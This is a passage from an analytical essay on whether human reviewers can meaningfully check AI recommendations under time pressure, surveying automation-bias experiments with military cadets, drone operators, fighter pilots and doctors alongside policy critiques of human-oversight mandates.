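Extra time is of little use if people can't do the checking. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers install a computer because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job properly. If the computer processes more factors, more quickly, than a person can, the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge argues that the operator has "an impossible task" if the engineers installed the computer because human judgment was inadequate.

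Time pressure makes it harder to take over from an automatic system. According to Bainbridge, operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the process was doing, whereas someone who has to take over suddenly must act on minimal information. Even slower checking can hurt performance. In a 1980 study that Bainbridge cites, operators performed worse with a computer's help because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response, or not building the plant if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

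One reply is that a reviewer doesn't need to repeat the computer's reasoning if the reviewer knows something the computer doesn't. For example, a call to a nearby unit might reveal that a family moved into the building yesterday. This seems right, but the reviewer needs time to make the call. Bainbridge also warned that people who watch a display where almost nothing changes lose concentration after roughly thirty minutes, however motivated they are. This is a serious problem for someone supervising an automatic gun on a quiet night, but less so for an officer with a constant stream of cases.

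*The ironies of human factors* (2025) defends operators more broadly, arguing that variability in how people work is indispensable and not just a source of error. But better technology doesn't seem to have removed the problems Bainbridge described. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the ironies remained even though systems had become faster and more reliable. Strauch, in an article also called *Ironies of Automation*, judged them still unresolved.

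Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, applies a similar criticism to the law. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policy documents and argued that most research suggests people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies call for. Such policies can therefore make matters worse, because an agency can justify a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who reviews it. Workload is part of the problem. Commenting on Google's spam protection, Green said that the overseers "have many cases to review" (quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

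Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, much as the NRC puts it on the plant. Green does not want agencies simply to drop human review or governments to ban all algorithms.

Defenders of human review can answer that "reliably" is a demanding standard. In the example where a wrong strike does ten times as much harm as a missed one, a reviewer who caught only a fifth of the errors still prevented harm. That supports having a reviewer, but it doesn't justify using an algorithm that makes so many errors. Green's remedy would also be hard to apply to targeting software, because much of the evidence would be secret. Members of Congress with security clearances could review it instead, but Green has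 public approval in mind.

### What the person is there to do, and who takes the blame

The accuracy formula covers only one reason for having a person in the loop. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles. A person may be there to correct errors, keep the system resilient when something fails, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, or answer for the result. A person may also stand in for human values, slow the process down, preserve a human job, or connect the system with the people who use it.

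Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers often add a person without choosing which role that person should play. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". These lawmakers expect a person to make up for the algorithm's weaknesses, and overlook the new problems that arise when people and machines work together. Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the whole system, including its design, its staff and the organization around it. They cite railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices as successful examples.

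A mandate would be easier to test if lawmakers chose a specific role for the officer. If the role is to correct errors, testers can measure the share of errors the officer catches. If it is to slow things down, a 24-second approval is a failure even when the target is correct. But roles can conflict, since a ship's crew can't slow down an engagement and also stop a missile in time. Lawmakers might also choose a role that doesn't require careful review, since an officer who approves a strike in seconds can still be formally accountable for it.

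Madeleine Clare Elish describes the danger of this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and protects the technology's reputation, despite having had limited control over what happened. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Green similarly argues that human oversight lets vendors and agencies shift accountability onto lower-level staff.

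The threat of blame could make a reviewer with four minutes check more carefully, but a reviewer with 24 seconds has few ways to be more careful except to refuse more often. If that reviewer refused a fifth of all recommendations at random, fewer wrong strikes would go ahead, but accuracy in the earlier example would fall by 16 percentage points and the reviewer would still not be examining the cases.

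Removing the operator would not by itself make the right people responsible either. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it whose choices shape AI products. For weapons, those people would include the commander who decides how many recommendations each officer must handle. A time test would make that commander's responsibility easier to establish. If testers had found that the checks needed three minutes and the commander allowed 24 seconds, investigators would have good reason to examine the commander's decision as well as the actions of the officer who pressed the key.

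## Experiments with soldiers, cadets and the public

Two of the rates in the accuracy formula have to be measured by experiment, the share of a machine's errors that people catch and the share of its good advice that they reject. Researchers have measured something close to these rates with American cadets, Belgian officers, German fighter pilots and Israeli military personnel. The results conflict on whether people trust the machine too much or too little. Few of the experiments compared shorter and longer decision times, which is necessary to test the effect of time pressure.

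### Aircraft identification at West Point

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how well 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, could tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more experience were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew AI best. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge.

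A group of 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point did the same task in May 2025. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets were all taking a compulsory course in international relations. Just under half of those invited took part, in return for a tiny bonus on their course mark.

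Participants first practised on five pictures with no time limit, judging each aircraft by the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. After each picture, they learned whether they had been right. Ten scored rounds followed, with limits of 10 or 7 seconds and some of the features partly or wholly hidden. After answering, participants usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, or was still undergoing it. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it.

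The main comparison covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye. Cadets gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). Cadets also responded to the more useful label, changing their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still undergoing testing. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference to them. Neither label made a significant difference to the young members of the public.

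| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in untimed practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials where the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Its figures are about twice as high mainly because the model includes only trials in which the AI was wrong, roughly half of the total. Of the cadets' 516 trials, about 258 would have had wrong advice, and 20 out of 258 is 7.8%. For the public, 143 out of about 796 is 18%. The higher figures are more useful for judging a reviewer because they show how often a wrong recommendation misled someone.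 The cadets' figure is fairly imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4% to 12.1%.

### How often the cadets refused good advice

By the paper's measure, both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often than they accepted incorrect advice. They did so in about 45% of trials, with no significant difference between the groups. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

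The 45% probably overstates algorithm aversion considerably. The paper counts advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. It describes selecting trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the totals suggest that it also included rounds in which the AI agreed. Cadets gave 2,360 answers, about 44% of them in rounds with AI advice. Half of those, about 519, would have been in the easier rounds, almost exactly the 516 that the paper analyzes. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

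The cadets' score makes more sense on this reading. They "rejected" correct advice 229 times out of roughly 258, or 89%. That rate is unsurprising if most of them had the right answer to begin with, but it would be extraordinary if they had disagreed with the AI each time. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The finding about wrong advice is sounder, because a participant could follow wrong advice only by abandoning a correct answer.

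### What set the cadets apart

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Their model only weakly supports the role of AI exposure. Cadets knew much more about AI than the public did, but in the model a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. Practice scores did not predict it either. This is a little surprising, because the public's 52% is barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

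The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were all at an American academy and 72% male, while the public sample came from nine countries and was 43% male. The cadets expect to use such systems in combat. They were also warier of AI from the start, since more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing.

The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became familiar in between, which could affect the comparison. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognizing a wing shape does not depend on knowing about technology. Their reply is fair for the task itself, but less convincing for how people react to advice labelled as coming from an AI.

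The experiment did not test omission errors, because participants could correct an answer only if advice had appeared. It also did not measure the effect of time pressure, because every round with advice had a time limit. The only untimed rounds were practice rounds without advice. The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public when both had a few seconds, but it is unknown how either group would have done with a minute.

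### Drone operators with fifteen seconds or four

A group at Belgium's Royal Military Academy in Brussels has tested time pressure more directly. Its first task, described in *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), had 31 cadets watch a simulated radar display. The display showed 100 groups of ten allied soldiers and, in two-thirds of trials, an enemy. If a cadet left the enemy alone, five allies would die, but an attack might kill allies standing nearby. The computer either gave no help, gave processed information about the enemy and the risk, or made a recommendation.

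A later experiment by the same group, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), gave cadets an aggressive AI adviser, a conservative one or none. The advice influenced their decisions in morally difficult cases. Cadets reported feeling less responsible with either adviser. But an indirect measure of their sense of agency rose in the difficult cases, so a lower responsibility rating may not mean they felt less in control.

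The group then studied time pressure. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers to act as drone pilots and decide whether to attack a group of enemies. Each scenario described the risks to civilians, allies and infrastructure. Attacking was clearly right in some scenarios, holding back was clearly right in others, and the rest had a serious moral case on both sides. Participants had 15 seconds to decide in half the blocks of trials and 4 seconds in the other half, and they worked both with and without AI advice. After seeing the outcome, they rated their responsibility for the decision from −100 to 100.

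| Condition | Average responsibility rating |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.2 |
| With AI | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds | 70.8 |
| Morally difficult scenarios, 15 seconds | 73.8 |
| Morally difficult scenarios, 4 seconds | 70.3 |

Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly called for it, 2% of those that clearly did not, and 60% of the difficult ones. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the AI or the time limit on these choices. Participants' sense of responsibility fell by six points with AI and by two and a half under time pressure, which are small drops on a 200-point scale. Even hurried participants felt mostly responsible.

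Salatino and colleagues take the lower ratings under time pressure as support for the idea that haste leads people to rely too much on machines. The ratings are weak support for this, because a person can feel less responsible for a decision and still make it in the same way, and there is no sign of a change in the attack rates.

*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint with a very similar design, is a stronger test because its AI was sometimes obviously wrong. Cadets and officers were more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations with AI assistance. Time pressure did not increase this effect, and it did not significantly change moral decisions by itself. Participants felt less responsible when working with the AI, especially under time pressure, but seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI made a mistake. Some of the same people may have taken part in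 both experiments, so the two sets of findings may not be independent.

### Why four seconds may have been enough

These Belgian results are the most direct evidence on the question, and they go against the common assumption that a hurried officer will defer more to the machine. But an experiment with 36 people, each tested under every condition, has a good chance of detecting a shift of about half a standard deviation and could easily miss a smaller one, which could matter a great deal across thousands of strikes.

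The task may also have taken too little time for a four-second limit to interfere much. If participants with four seconds had been guessing, they would have attacked in about half of the plain cases, and the averages for those cases would not have been close to 96% and 2%. Four seconds was evidently enough to read a scenario and recognise the right response, at least in the trials that participants answered in time. For the officer deciding about a building, a similar limit would still leave time to open the drone footage. The experiment therefore tests how people decide when haste makes checking uncomfortable, and provides little evidence about what they do when there is no time to check.

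Practice may have helped as well. According to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, officers rated 128 scenarios and the researchers kept 15 difficult ones. The conference experiment had four blocks of 15 difficult trials. If every block used the same 15 scenarios, participants saw each one four times and may have remembered their earlier decisions.

According to the supplement, the officers who helped select the difficult scenarios chose to attack only 20% of the time, compared with 60% for participants in the conference experiment. If both groups saw the same scenarios, this gap is far larger than any the paper reports for AI or time pressure. Who makes the decision may therefore matter more than how much time they have.

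Other experiments have found that time pressure harms performance. In one from 2024, described by Salatino and colleagues, people assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with automated advice, and noticed fewer of the automation's errors with 12 seconds per decision than with 25. In a luggage-screening experiment from 2022, people did worse with 4.5 seconds per X-ray than with 9, with or without a machine's help, and those who had the machine agreed with many of its wrong recommendations.

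Even the luggage experiment can be read in different ways. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on software for pathologists, cites it as a case in which people relied less on automation when time was short. Both readings could be right, since people in a hurry may ignore the machine more often and still miss many of its errors. The paper contrasts the experiment with one from 2008, in which people under time pressure relied more on automation, and suggests that the effect depends on the task. This fits the contrast between the Belgian drones and the uncrewed vehicles. Choosing the best of several vehicles probably takes longer than recognizing that an attack would kill civilians, so 12 seconds for the first task may be tighter than 4 seconds for the second.

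### Fighter pilots with a new target every 20 seconds

Dudek (2025) tested eight experienced pilots in a flight simulator in Munich for *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit*, a dissertation on commanding drones from a fighter cockpit. A new cluster of objects appeared on their map every 20 seconds. The pilots had to order a drone to attack the main target in each cluster, choosing the direction of attack and the type of fuse so that the blast destroyed every enemy object and no neutral one.

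Each pilot flew two missions of 24 clusters. In one, the software filled in the settings and the pilot could change them. In the other, the pilot entered the settings first and the software flagged them if it found a better solution. The software gave faulty advice on four clusters in each mission. Dudek told the pilots beforehand that the software could make mistakes and that they were responsible for the result.

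The pilots did well with the software that filled in the settings. They dealt with 160 clusters, excluding those with no clean solution, and would have sent 24 wrong orders if they had approved all of the software's settings. They sent four wrong orders and left about ten targets unattacked. In terms of the accuracy formula, they caught nearly all of the software's errors and spoiled about 2% of its correct settings. The typical order took 6.3 seconds.

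Before each of those four wrong orders, the pilot had adjusted the software's settings and misjudged the result, so none came from blind trust. Two of the misjudgments happened because the map was zoomed in too far to show everything around the target. In one of the four cases, the software's settings had also been wrong.

The second system, which was meant to keep pilots thinking for themselves, did not help them deal with the software's errors as Dudek had expected. Pilots sent five wrong orders, three of them because they accepted a faulty correction without checking it. Some had learned to use the system as a shortcut, and on eight occasions pilots deliberately submitted poor settings so that the software would supply better ones. One of the three unchecked acceptances began that way. Orders also took longer, at 10.6 seconds, which probably added to the pressure because another cluster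 was always on its way.

The experiment had only eight pilots and nine wrong orders in total, so it is weak evidence about how the two systems compare. Dudek also did not vary the interval between clusters, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of time. It is mainly useful as a counterexample to the view that people under time pressure can only rubber-stamp recommendations. These pilots could check a recommendation at a glance because their map showed the expected area of damage around the target. An officer deciding whether a building holds fighters or civilians has no comparable display.

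### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare*, which appeared online in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, used a detailed replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments and showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the software's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

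*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives more detail about what is evidently the same study, which Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but the gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias and criticizes legal scholars for treating it as an established fact about targeting. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

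Officers who approve fewer strikes when software proposes them than when people do may still approve too many of the software's. Suppose that only 40 of every 100 proposed strikes deserve approval, whoever proposes them. If officers approve 80 of a human analyst's proposals and 70 of the software's, they are averse to the algorithm by this comparison. But they have still approved at least 30 bad strikes proposed by the software, along with at least 40 proposed by the analyst.

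The result is evidence against the popular idea that soldiers defer to a machine because it is a machine. The study had more than 2,000 participants from a military that uses such systems, so it is much harder to dismiss than a study of a few dozen cadets. But the aversion may depend on people knowing where a recommendation came from. In a headquarters, an analyst might include the software's suggestion in an ordinary intelligence file, and the officer who approves the strike might then trust it as if it were human work.

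Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions a time limit. The study therefore bears on whether military personnel are inclined to trust targeting software, but leaves open whether they would still be inclined to trust it with a queue of cases waiting.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement arises because the experiments used the word "bias" for different measurements. The same officer could look too trusting in one experiment and too sceptical in another.

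| Study | What would count as too much trust | How often the advice was wrong | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | About half the time | 7 or 10 seconds; no untimed comparison |
| *Split-Second Decisions* | Following wrong or morally questionable advice | Sometimes, and obviously | High or low time pressure |
| Dudek | Sending an order with the software's faulty settings | 4 clusters in 24 | New cluster every 20 seconds |
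| *Black Box Warfare* | Approving strikes more readily when software proposes them | Not part of the comparison | No limit mentioned |

In a simulator study of 17 active-duty military aviators, the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) found that the aviators' stated trust in automation was not enough to predict how they used it.

At West Point, participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and people tend to stand by what they have already said. An officer in an operations room sees the machine's recommendation first and may never form a separate opinion. The West Point figures may therefore understate how often officers would accept a wrong recommendation in practice. However, in Dudek's study, asking pilots for their own answer first did not reduce their errors, though some of those pilots had stopped giving a sincere answer.

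The advice in these experiments was also unusually bad. People have good reason to doubt an AI that is wrong half the time, as at West Point, in rounds where they can see the mistake for themselves. An army would be unlikely to buy such a system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of automation bias with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Reliable targeting software could therefore make fewer errors in total, but the person checking its advice could be more likely to miss each one.

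Higher stakes seem to make people less willing to follow the software. Israeli personnel were most reluctant to follow it when many civilians might die, whereas misidentifying an aircraft in a picture harms nobody, even in the story. If this holds outside the laboratory, officers would be most careful with strikes that could kill many civilians. In the Belgian preprint, however, the AI made people more likely to follow questionable recommendations even in morally serious cases.

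Training also differs, though its effect is hard to separate from the other differences between fighter pilots and students. The pilots had flown real aircraft, practised with the software for 25 minutes, and heard that it made mistakes. Members of the public had five practice pictures. Researchers who study doctors encounter many of the same differences, but they can often check a diagnosis later against a biopsy.

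The task may explain more of the results than anything else. Machines can help with some military work. For example, *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* reports that 28 soldiers in a virtual environment detected targets better with automatic help. People also catch errors quickly when the evidence is in front of them, as the pilots did with the damage map. None of the experiments required participants to get evidence from somewhere else, the check a hurried officer would drop first.

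### What no laboratory study reproduces

Participants in all these studies knew that nobody would die. Researchers can simulate an explosion or describe a civilian family, but they cannot make an officer afraid of killing that family, or afraid that an enemy allowed to escape will kill a friend. Participants can also refuse without having to answer to a superior or risk their careers, so the laboratory automatically meets one of the four conditions for a real decision, the power to refuse without penalty.

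The studies are also short. The cadets at West Point typically finished in 12 minutes, and the pilots flew missions of 24 clusters. A reviewer in wartime may work shift after shift, short of sleep, with software that has been right for weeks. That reviewer's trust might be much harder to shake than trust in a program that a researcher has just introduced. Habit could also make the reviewer faster at spotting a certain kind of mistake, so it is not certain in which direction the studies err.

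Each participant also worked largely alone, whereas in a real operation the pressure may come from the organization. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, so that even an officer who judged its accuracy correctly would have to defer to it. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

Shereshevsky argues, on theoretical rather than experimental grounds, that the number of targets is a deeper danger than automation bias. In Shereshevsky's example, a human-led process might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. Armed forces have never been obliged to attack every lawful target, and often lacked the means to find them all. An officer might judge each of the 50 cases carefully and correctly, and so score perfectly in an experiment that assesses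 one decision at a time, yet still take part in far more destruction than before.

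## Experiments with doctors given AI advice

Medical experiments avoid several problems that complicate the military ones. Researchers often know the right answer, either from a biopsy or from years of follow-up in which no cancer appeared. They can recruit practising doctors to do something close to their ordinary work. They can also deliberately give wrong advice in chosen cases, then compare the doctors' answers with those of colleagues who received good advice or with what the same doctors decided alone.

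The choice of comparison matters because AI advice can affect a doctor in several ways. It can lead the doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis or to fix a wrong one. Reading it takes time, though the doctor may save some by not working out the case alone. A study that reports only average accuracy combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit from right advice, and it leaves out the effect on time.

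### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this estimate before some genetic tests, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. The experts first worked alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a 10-second countdown. The AI was a real model that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

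An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been correct without AI gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong without AI gave a correct answer after seeing correct advice. The table adds figures from *Stuck on Suggestions*, a fuller analysis of the same experiment.

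| Measure | No time limit | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 percentage points | 15.3 percentage points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 percentage points | 12.2 percentage points |
| Reliance on the AI's estimate (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct first judgments abandoned for wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 percentage points | 27.8 percentage points |

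The reliance score measures how far an expert moved towards the AI's estimate. An expert who first estimated 20%, saw the AI's 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5.

The time limit made no difference to how often experts abandoned a correct judgment, but with only 19 cases in each condition, the experiment could have missed a true difference of about four percentage points in either direction. The errors were larger under the countdown, but Rosbach and colleagues did not test that difference for statistical significance. The cases varied so much that a rough 95% interval runs from 4 points smaller to 21 points larger. There is firmer evidence that experts moved further towards the AI's estimate when they were hurried (p = 0.017), which helps or hurts depending on whether the AI is right.

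The 7% is a share of all the estimates made with AI, including those where the advice was right or the expert had already been wrong. The share must be higher among cases in which an expert who had the right answer received wrong advice. But some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, because an expert who judges the same image twice may give estimates on different sides of 25% even without advice. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often that happens.

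The same caution applies to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI. Adopting wrong advice caused harm in only 12 observations (0.2%). The rate may be low because the pathologists were vigilant or because the AI seldom gave them wrong advice.

### Faulty advice from a language model

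*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that researchers in Pakistan ran between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT if they wished. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

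Physicians given the faulty advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

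These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the gap in leading diagnoses on the other three would be about 37 points. But part of that gap comes from the help the comparison group got from good advice, and nobody worked without advice. So the trial shows that faulty advice is much worse than good advice, but not how much worse it is than no advice. It also can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had it. The physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, so haste probably doesn't explain most of their mistakes.

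In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. The study had no randomised comparison group. Accuracy rose from 70.8% (95% confidence interval 67.0% to 74.5%) before the advice to 82.6% (80.0% to 85.2%) after it. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

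When doctors were wrong, they adopted the AI's correct answer 64.3% of the time (56.9% to 71.4%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time (51.0% to 78.4%). By this measure the doctors distinguished good advice from bad, but they still abandoned about one in three correct answers when the AI disagreed.

According to the published counts, the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so accepting every answer would have given an accuracy of 87.5%. The doctors ended up with the right answer in about a third of the cases where the AI was wrong, and with a wrong answer in about a tenth of the cases where it was right. Their overall accuracy was therefore 82.6%, about five percentage points lower than the AI's. The AI's advice improved the doctors' accuracy, but a hospital that wanted only the highest score on these questions would have done better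 without the doctors' review.

Doctors who had the right answer abandoned it more often when they thought a source cited by the AI supported its wrong answer. They did so in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. The sources looked like independent evidence even though the program had selected them.

Another study, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, had more encouraging results for experts. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts deferred to AI advice about skin conditions even when it was wrong, while primary care clinicians resisted its mistakes. But the non-experts judged whether a mole was cancerous, while the clinicians listed possible diagnoses, so expertise may not account for the whole difference. Users also deferred more if they saw the AI's explanation before forming their own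 view, an order that the West Point experiment did not test.

Doctors seem to check routine paperwork less carefully than a puzzling diagnosis. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates, and 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe. No group wrote replies from scratch, so it is unclear how many errors the physicians would have made by themselves.

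### What experience protects against

The best-known comparison of novices and experts is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed an AI had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

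| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right (± standard deviation) | Correct ratings when it was wrong (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% ± 11.7 | 19.8% ± 14.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% ± 10.1 | 24.8% ± 11.6 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% ± 4.2 | 45.5% ± 9.1 |

Experience made a large difference when the AI's suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was correct. Even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more often than the right one after a wrong suggestion. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the study had no readings without AI, so its figures combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the loss of help from correct ones. The suggestions were also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than a hospital would accept in a commercial product.

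A smaller study published in July 2026 supplied the missing comparison. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers judged 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% alone and 39% with the tool (p = 0.002). These misses are omission errors, which the West Point experiment could not test. Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers also looked at those images slightly less intently when they used the tool. False alarms did not have the same effect. Readers correctly cleared 21% of the healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged when they worked alone, and 39% with the tool.

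Less experienced readers may be more vulnerable to false alarms from AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of nine readers, found that inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without false alarms, but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both cases. Each group had about three readers, so one unusually steady expert could account for much of the difference between groups.

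The people most vulnerable to wrong advice also tend to gain the most from correct advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain. *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), a larger study using wound images, suggests how the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice can cancel out. Among 223 physicians and nurses, the odds of a correct decision were ten times as high with a correct recommendation, and wrong recommendations lowered accuracy correspondingly. Overall, participants did not do clearly better or worse with AI than alone. Their trust in AI had no significant effect,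 much as stated trust was a poor guide to behaviour among American military aviators.

### Whether advice saves time

The medical trials give little support for cutting review time on the expectation that software will make reviewers faster. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 50 physicians. Those with access to GPT-4 spent a median of 519 seconds on each case, against 565 for those with conventional resources. The estimated saving was 82 seconds, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 195 seconds saved to 31 seconds lost. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning either.

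In a later trial on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). The mammography readers who used the commercial tool spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no prompts and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. Some of the extra time may reflect harder images, but each prompt also gave the reader something else to check. If a hospital had shortened its appointments in advance, the physicians in the GPT-4 trial might have lost the time that made the advice useful.

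These trials also provide little evidence about urgent care. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that most randomised studies have used written cases instead of live consultations. A physician who has ten minutes to read a printed history works under different conditions from a nurse answering a sepsis alarm.

### Time pressure across fields

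Reviews often list time pressure as a cause of automation bias, but there is less evidence for this than for the bias itself. Ethical Psychology (2026) summarizes an older systematic review of 74 studies in healthcare, aviation and other fields. A meta-analysis found that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so an error rate of 20% would become about 25%. The review named workload, task complexity and time pressure as factors that strain people's attention, but the 26% figure does not measure the effect of time pressure.

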